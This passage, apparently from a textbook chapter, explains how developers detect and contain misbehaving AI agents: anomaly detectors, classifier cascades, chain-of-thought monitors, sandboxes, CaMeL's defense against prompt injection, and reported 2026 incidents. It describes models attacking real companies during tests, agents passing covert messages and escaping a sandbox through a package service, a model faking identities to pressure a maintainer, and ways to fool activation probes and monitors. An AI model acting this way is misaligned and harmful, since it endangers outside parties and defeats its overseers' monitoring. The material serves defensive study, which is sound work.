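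Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one that rose with the size of an invoice and one that rose with how carefully the agent checked it. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the agent normally checks large invoices more carefully. If both numbers are one unit above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is 0.2/0.19, or about 1. If the first is one unit above average and the second is one unit below, d² is 3.8/0.19, or 20. Both activations are the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither contains an unusual number. The second has a larger d² because it combines a large invoice with a light check, which is unusual for this agent.

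Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which makes small anomalies hard to detect. Over ordinary inputs, the average squared Mahalanobis distance, d², equals the number of dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions and normally distributed activations, d² has a standard deviation of about 89, so an anomaly that adds 20 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Developers can measure fewer dimensions, but then they have to guess which ones an anomaly would affect.

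An unusual input may also be harmless, such as the bakery's first email in Portuguese. A detector can miss harmful behaviour that is routine. If the agent has always paid doubtful invoices, those payments are in the data that defined "ordinary", so d will be small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which needs particular conditions. An anomaly detector has a reasonable chance only against context-dependent misalignment.

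### An ordinary answer for an unusual reason

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, proposed a more ambitious version in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). His standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge its plans by whether a camera will still show the diamond afterwards. Normally the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there, but a plan that faked the camera's picture would pass the same test even if a thief took the diamond.

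The proposal starts from a trusted set of cases in which nobody tampered with the camera. Researchers look for an explanation of how the network's parts combine to predict "the camera will show a diamond" in these cases. When the network makes the same prediction about a new plan, they check whether the old explanation still accounts for it. If it doesn't, the prediction has some other cause, and a person examines the plan before anyone carries it out.

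The method doesn't require anyone to label examples of tampering or imagine how it might happen. For the bakery, the trusted set would contain reports that a supplier had confirmed an account number, taken from cases where the confirming email existed. A report produced in some other way would raise an alarm even if its wording were identical. The method depends on explanations that researchers cannot yet produce for large networks, so tests have mostly used simpler measurements of activations instead.

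Those tests have had mixed results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector separated the untruthful answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of about 95%, but it may have been responding partly to the name, which preceded every error. Fabien Roger and colleagues created a harder test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), with four sets of text problems in which a model could make several measurements look good without achieving the intended result. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the four sets but fell short of the best possible score.

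Attackers can also adapt to detectors. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (December 2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would produce both a harmful answer and innocent-looking activations. These inputs evaded both probes and anomaly detectors. In some cases, a probe that had caught every harmful request caught none of the disguised ones, while the attack still produced harmful answers 90% of the time. On a more complex task, writing database code, disguising the activations made the model perform worse.

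Anomaly detection suits alignment research better than security research, because alignment researchers lack labelled examples and may not face anyone searching for gaps in the detector. However, there is less evidence that it works than there is for the classifiers that companies use against attackers.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer as the model produced it. The developers trained both on large amounts of synthetic data, generated from a "constitution" that defined which content to block and which to allow. They can respond to a new threat by changing the definitions and generating more data.

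The first version increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited where Anthropic could use it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was also structurally vulnerable to attackers who scattered a harmful request through a longer text or got the model to answer in terms that looked innocent without the question. Such tricks also confuse the model. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find tricks that impair the model less.

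The team replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the pair, so they then arranged two classifiers in a cascade, much as Google DeepMind did for Gemini. The first checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second.

If a check by the second classifier costs 1 unit, a check by the first costs about a third of a unit. The first refers about 10% of traffic, so the average cost per exchange is

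1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that compute, so it offers the most room for savings. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's activations, which takes almost no compute. The probe refers 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which lowers the average to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much as before.

A probe that can interrupt an answer has to score every token, but its training labels only mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. A harmful exchange may begin exactly like a harmless one, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give their shared opening an uncertain score of about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, and averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a high score on one token would not stop an answer. When an exchange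 is referred to the second classifier, the system combines that classifier's score with the probe's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they did better than either alone.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
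| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute. It refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, on which it ran in the background. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.38% for the first version, but the team's rebuilt version of that older design already refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

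The evidence on robustness is weaker. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, meaning a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No method worked on all eight. At the older pair's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate, so the improvement could partly be luck.

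Human testers may also miss what a longer or faster search would find. Experts working outside the paid programme found jailbreaks that got past the cascade of two classifiers on all eight questions, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's automated attacker, Anvil, has since outperformed human testers against the company's biological weapons classifiers.

### Traffic that no classifier checked

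All these figures describe traffic that passes through the classifiers, but for eleven months a large amount of Anthropic's traffic did not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not run them on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate the answers.

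About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, often without checks that could have stopped even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic's reviewers never saw the flags that would have alerted them to a problem.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. Claude rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also concluded that other undiscovered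 gaps are now more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low.

If a share c of harmful requests reaches a classifier that catches a share r of them, the overall detection rate is c × r. An attacker who learned which 1% of a company's traffic its classifiers don't cover would send every request that way, so c would be zero, even though the company might put it at 0.99 based on its coverage. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

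A misaligned model can end up in a gap in safeguards or monitoring without looking for one. The cybersecurity tests in which Claude models attacked real systems ran without the usual cyber safeguards, because those would have interfered with measuring the models' abilities. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. These tests are also unusually likely to bring out such behaviour, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles.

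The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's case for low risk relies partly on the claim that it would notice serious misbehaviour in its records. Yet Anthropic did not notice three attacks on real systems until a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even with complete coverage, a good detector mostly raises false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose that one record in a million is bad, and that a detector catches 95% of bad records and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In 100 million records, 100 are bad and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about a million good ones. The share of flags that are real is

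95 / (95 + 1,000,000) ≈ 1/10,500.

Catching all 100 bad records would hardly change the share of flags that are correct, because nearly all the flags come from good records. Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would help far more, raising that share to about one in 106.

A second stage can have a similar effect. Each flag from an independent detector multiplies the odds that a record is bad by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.95/0.01 = 95. Odds that start at one in a million rise to about 1 in 10,500 after one flag and about 1 in 111 after two. After three flags, the record is nearly as likely to be bad as good. But requiring all three flags catches only 0.95³, or 86%, of bad records. The gain is also smaller in practice, because detectors that learned from similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

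How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what it does with flagged requests. If one request in a million sought help with weapons, nearly all of the 500 refusals per million from Anthropic's final classifier would be mistakes. Each mistake would annoy a user, which a company can accept. But it could not investigate or ban 500 users for every real offender, so those decisions need further evidence.

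Human reviewers can prolong problems if they get used to dismissing flags. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly rejected some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept the tasks in use for longer. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of its training tasks and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

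Anthropic's search for attacks by its own models involved events much rarer than one in a million. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have had internet access, and it missed one incident. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

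The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Reading these at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them in the second stage. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first stage looked for an internet connection, which every attack of this kind requires, rather than trying to recognise the attack itself. This is a sensible way to discard 98% of the data without losing many real cases. It would not help find a model that quietly sabotaged code on an isolated machine, because that needs no connection.

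Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, so an attack that looked different might have been easier to miss.

### Replaying monitors on the incidents

Anthropic also ran its monitors on the saved transcripts of three of the four incidents to see which actions each would have flagged. Monitors that block actions before they happen have to be quick, and every false alarm interrupts the work. Offline monitors check records afterwards and can take longer, but they can't prevent the harm they find.

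Anthropic's new live monitors, which look for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, reliably caught the behaviour. When a monitor flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This result is welcome, but it is the least the monitors should achieve, because Anthropic built them in response to the incidents. Their performance on a different kind of incident is unknown.

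The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would also have blocked all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens. They were triggered by the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped the legitimate test before the model did anything wrong. Anthropic does not use them in such tests for this reason. When the classifiers scored only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of its turns in each transcript.

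Two other monitors had to distinguish harmful actions from permitted ones. One was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the coding agent work without asking for approval at each step. The other was an offline monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts, including the chain of thought.

| Model in the incident | Actions blocked by auto mode | Offline monitor, with the chain of thought | Offline monitor, without it |
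|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but only because the model wrote about the harm | No flags |

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. The offline monitor accepted this claim and treated the attack as part of a permitted exercise. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results, the same monitor flagged about half the actions.

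However, removing the reasoning would have been the wrong choice for the internal research model. That model's reasoning eventually identified the system it had reached as real. Without the reasoning, its actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the monitor flagged nothing. Auto mode may have performed poorly for the same reason, since its instructions allowed the intended activities of such exercises.

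The simplest response would be to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version flags something. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also double the cost of monitoring and produce both versions' false alarms. Anthropic plans to make the offline monitor harder to mislead, and in the meantime is running an additional classifier designed for incidents like these.

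Security researchers know that attackers write text to deceive the people or systems that read it, so they would naturally treat an untrusted model's chain of thought as possibly deceptive too. Alignment researchers have more reason to read it, because it is often the best evidence of why a model acted as it did. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor, whether or not the model intended to, so a monitor can't rely on a model's account of its situation even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

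### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, also make chain-of-thought monitoring harder because they reveal less in their written reasoning or can do more without it. Lindsey therefore wants better monitors that examine activations directly.

The replay shows that the first cases a developer would stop detecting are those revealed only by what the model writes down. If the internal research model had realised what it had done but not written it down, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing.

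Training can also make the reasoning less reliable. If a developer rewards or penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while acting on something else. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but it found in 2026 that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally included the chain of thought in the reward.

Anthropic's risk assessment depends heavily on its models' written reasoning. The first claim in its August Risk Report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, Anthropic bases this claim on evidence that the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at leaving things out of their chain of thought, and it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The assessment covers events up to 15 July 2026, before Mythos 5.2 came out in November. That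 model is much better at unwritten reasoning, so Anthropic can't simply apply the claim to it.

Activation monitors do not need the model to write anything, but developers have few confirmed examples of a model privately concluding that its target is real and attacking anyway.

### Many attackers and many copies of one model

Attackers usually need many attempts, so a security team can often catch an attacker even if its monitor misses most of them. If a monitor catches each attempt independently with probability r, the chance that it misses all n attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. A monitor that catches only 30% of attempts has about a 3% chance of missing ten in a row. Once it catches one, the company can ban the account. The testers who needed 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk jailbreak had permission, but a criminal would risk a ban with each attempt.

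Attackers respond to bans by opening new accounts or spreading their attempts across many accounts, so the company also has to recognise when accounts belong to the same person. Still, each ban makes the attacker spend more time and money and has little effect on anyone else.

Banning a model is different because the company can stop one copy of the bakery's agent, but every other customer's copy has the same weights and the same flaw. The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 was a small example, in which four separate runs of one test all attacked the same real company.

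Repetition also gives less protection when a model defeats a monitor the same way each time, because the attempts are not independent and (1 − r)ⁿ no longer applies. The offline monitor had many opportunities to flag Mythos 5 during its long run, but the same claim that nothing was real kept appearing. If 100 copies of a model made that argument, the monitor might well miss all 100.

Anthropic uses the repetition argument in its Risk Report, reasoning that a model would have to think about causing a catastrophe so often that the company would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts this, partly because the warning signs might look like the milder misbehaviour that developers already detect and tolerate. The argument is weaker for a model with a single habit that its monitors accept than for one that misbehaves in varied ways. Shared weights do help in one respect, because a developer who confirms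 a failure in one copy knows to suspect it in all of them.

Security teams also get far more practice, because attackers constantly give them new examples to learn from. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and attempted biological misuse. The attackers included criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups, and the more sophisticated ones test the company's safeguards continuously. Anthropic uses what it learns from each case to strengthen those safeguards, and shares information with other developers and the authorities where appropriate. Attackers also learn from these encounters.

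Paid testers add many more attack attempts. Cunningham and colleagues could compare their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the classifiers, enough to measure an attack success rate of 1.4%. Anthropic replayed three incidents through its monitors. Auto mode would have stopped two of them, but with so few cases its true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval). Waiting for more incidents would narrow that range, but each one could involve an attack on a real company. Alignment researchers therefore have to learn as much as they can from each incident and create simulated ones, though a model may recognise these as tests.

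## Limiting what a failing model can reach

Monitors miss some failures and detect others too late, so developers also restrict what a model can do when it fails. Engineers call this containment, and many of its measures can serve both security and alignment. Related research examines how people can get useful work from a model that might be working against them.

### Layers of containment

The developer of the bakery's agent can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop programs inside it from affecting anything outside. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer in software, is a strong form of sandbox. A program that takes over the virtual machine still has to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine before it can reach the real computer.

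The agent can't work in complete isolation, because it has to read emails and make payments. The developer therefore blocks all outbound connections except those to the mail server and the payment service. Within those services, the developer gives the agent only the permissions it needs, so it might be able to read invoices but not delete them, and pay existing suppliers but not add new ones.

A separate program outside the sandbox holds the bank password, checks each payment request, and adds the password to it. A misbehaving agent can still request a bad payment, but it can't copy or share the password.

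Two further layers respond once something has gone wrong: live monitoring, and a person who can stop other copies of the agent, cancel its access and decide when to restart it.

Several layers protect much better than one only if they fail independently. If three layers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if all three share a flaw that lets 1 attempt in 1,000 through, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, and a fourth layer with the same flaw would barely improve it. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 attempts is 63%, and developers run some tests many thousands of times.

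### Blocking outbound traffic

In 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The reasons it gives for stronger security include theft of its models' weights and its own models hacking their way out of its systems. Blocking outbound traffic helps against both threats, but in different ways.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitors, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't get the copy back. But the weights are a very large file, so limiting how much data can leave the network can be a good defence against theft, even if some data still gets out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the network lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights takes 200 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

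A model acting outside its task may need to send very little data. An attack on another company's website can fit in a kilobyte, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would allow ten million such messages. To contain the model, the developer has to control where traffic goes as well as its volume. That includes indirect routes, because an approved service with its own internet connection may pass on the model's requests.

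The two threats are the same if a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Otherwise, each requires additional measures. A thief might avoid the network by bribing an employee, so Anthropic also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This does little to stop a model from misusing the connections it needs for its work.

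### How CaMeL contains prompt injection

Blocking traffic doesn't protect the bakery from prompt injection. The agent has to read emails, and it may use its legitimate permissions to follow instructions hidden in them. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed containing such attacks with a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning".

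CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the design divides work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads emails or other untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but can't use any tools.

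In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program before anything else happens. If the baker asks the agent to pay the flour mill's latest invoice, the plan might be:

```
email   = get_latest_email("flour mill")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, carries out these steps. A hidden instruction in the email to forward the bakery's customer list has no effect, because the plan has no step that forwards anything. But the hidden text could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number. Willison's original design had this weakness.

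CaMeL attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and any value calculated from another inherits its tags. The account number came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks a policy such as "pay only accounts on the approved list". If the payment violates the policy, the interpreter refuses or asks the baker.

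*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first of these protections control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new branch. The second protection, which covers the data passed to each tool, is only as good as its policies.

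Neither protection depends on recognising an attack, which Willison considers a major advantage over detectors, even those that catch 99% of attacks.

### What the protection costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. The paper combined each of 16 tasks with each of nine attacks, giving 144 pairs. In 97 pairs, the attack needed an action that would not normally appear in the plan, so separating the two models should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using the plan's own steps, which made the policies important.

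With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but a few attacks succeeded with the policies off. The most surprising successes involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program to carry out any instructions in the file, so the attacker could control what the program did even though the plan was fixed in advance.

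The policies also stopped a lot of legitimate work. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of the banking tasks without the policies and 37.5% with them. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but CaMeL also left many harmless tasks unfinished in a larger comparison. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL for this comparison, which may have affected its score.

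Agents complete fewer tasks when they have to plan without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a different set of 112 tasks, and its success rate averaged 21.6 percentage points below that of unprotected agents. The privileged model has to anticipate the format of every result, and it can't change its plan after reading something unexpected. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest of the five models tested, which suggests better planners will reduce it.

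CaMeL also takes more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on a typical task, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start approving everything.

### Later changes to CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that its guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In their experiment, a main agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker's instruction in the database reached the third agent as part of the main agent's request. The third agent treated the request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

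A new version of CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with the new version. The change reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

Computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen, are harder to protect because the planner can't see what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible situations. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

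An attacker can still deceive the model that reads the screen, so that the agent takes a branch that suits the attacker. For example, an advertisement might imitate a routine pop-up that the plan allows the agent to click. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes separate limits for each branch, with permissions that expire when the agent moves to another.

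Other researchers have strengthened the checks on data and plans. *The LLMbda Calculus* found cases where CaMeL lost track of a value's untrusted origin, and offers an alternative with mathematically proven tracking rules. Its planner can approve particular uses of untrusted data before the agent reads any of it. The agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with one of the three models tested, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across all three.

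Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. A bakery could require that

Always(payment to a new account ⇒ the baker has confirmed it).

The arrow means "only if". CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every possible sequence of steps and searches it for a sequence that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that sequence to the planner as an example of what to fix. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

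### A planner with the wrong goal

All these designs trust the planner. Foerster and colleagues assume that attackers can't access or modify it, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also assumes the user's first message is harmless. These assumptions make sense for prompt injection, but they don't cover a misaligned planner.

Suppose the bakery's planner learned in training that closing invoices earns a high score. It might write a plan that pays a doubtful invoice from an approved supplier without checking whether the flour arrived. CaMeL would carry out the plan as written, because the account is on the approved list and no attacker has interfered with the data.

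CaMeL's policies would still provide some protection. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the policies can block some unsafe actions even if the plan has been corrupted, and the same applies to a plan that was bad from the start. A complete plan is also easier to inspect than a series of decisions made one at a time. The baker could add a rule that every payment needs a delivery record. But each rule covers only a danger somebody anticipated, and a planner with access to the rules can search for harmful plans that satisfy all of them.

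### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

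OpenAI ran the models in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal package service that had its own internet connection. During training in May, agents began using this service to leave notes for each other, and then found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

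The agents used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later, agents found another way onto the internet.

The agents then searched for the answers to their test. Between 10 and 13 July, they entered Hugging Face's systems using passwords and keys that people had left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

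Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the tests after another alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

### Claude models and an open connection

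Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in tests run with Irregular, an outside company, when it first searched its transcripts. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that the machines had no internet access.

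In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It got credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

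The models used basic techniques and did not have to break out of anything. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of the incidents until late July. The two affected organisations it had contacted by then had not noticed the attacks. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during tests at Irregular, again because of an accidental internet connection and because the fictional target had a real company's name.

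### The UK institute's open test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates should be read with caution because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents left behind, so the runs were not fully independent.

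In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

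### Which layers failed

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but models found a way around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Main weakness in containment | A shared service with its own internet connection | Nobody verified that the sandbox was sealed | Few limits on where agents could connect |
| Live monitoring | General security alerts, but no monitoring of the chain of thought | None that stopped the attacks | General security alerts only |
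| Time from the first serious outside attack to stopping the tests | About 8 days | Up to three months | About 3 days |

A stronger sandbox would have helped in OpenAI's case but made little difference in the other two, because the internet connection at Irregular was already open and AISI's agents never tried to break out of their sandbox. Limits on outbound traffic would have helped in all three cases, provided they also covered indirect routes and somebody checked that they worked.

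OpenAI's case also shows that detection helps little without an adequate response. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough, because after OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, agents found a new route soon after the tests resumed. The leaders handling the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it. They repaired a compromised service without realising that agents in separate tests were working together.

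On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This change is sensible, but it will work only if severe alerts are rare enough for staff to take each one seriously.

OpenAI is also moving high-risk work into virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, and blocking indirect routes to the internet. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. During the response, it moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. That made the weights harder to steal and stopped staff from running the model by accident.

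Anthropic has asked outside testers to seal their sandboxes by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and keep the access keys outside the sandbox. It has also asked them to verify this setup before every test and monitor each run live. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and will require a specific reason for internet access.

Anthropic also recommends first having the model being tested try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. This is a good way to find flaws before an attacker or a less careful model does. It is weaker evidence that the sandbox would contain a misaligned model, which could find a flaw and not reveal it.

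### Realistic tests and sealed tests

A sealed sandbox can make an alignment test less informative, because empty networks, dummy accounts and missing websites all help a model recognise the test. A security team testing the sandbox itself doesn't have this problem, because a sandbox that contains the model is useful whether or not the model recognises the test.

Internet access makes a test more realistic but puts people at risk who have not agreed to take part. It can also spoil the results. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, found that agents sometimes use their tools to cheat on tests. An agent that looks up an answer online has not shown that it can solve the problem, just as the agents that searched Hugging Face did not show the skill OpenAI wanted to measure.

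Testers can compromise by providing saved copies of websites, simulated services or access to a short list of real sites. These are safer than full internet access, but a model may notice that pages are out of date or that a service gives odd answers. Testers also have to predict what the model will need. If they leave out something essential, the task may become impossible, and AISI and Anthropic both believe that impossible tasks can push models to act outside their instructions.

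The conflict is smaller for agents that will also be contained in ordinary use. If the bakery's agent can normally reach only the mail server and the payment service, a test with the same restrictions is realistic. The developer still needs convincing copies of those two services, but not of the whole internet. Cybersecurity tests are harder to isolate without losing realism, because they measure what a model could do for an attacker who has no such restrictions.

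### Telling a model about its surroundings

In its prompts, Anthropic told the models at Irregular that they had no internet access. If that had been true, any website they reached would have been part of the simulation, so the false statement gave the models a reason to treat real companies as fictional.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model reaches a website, and that 20% of sealed exercises include a simulated website like it. If the model starts out 50% sure that it has no internet access, the probability that the website is simulated is

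(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

If the prompt makes it 99% sure, the probability becomes

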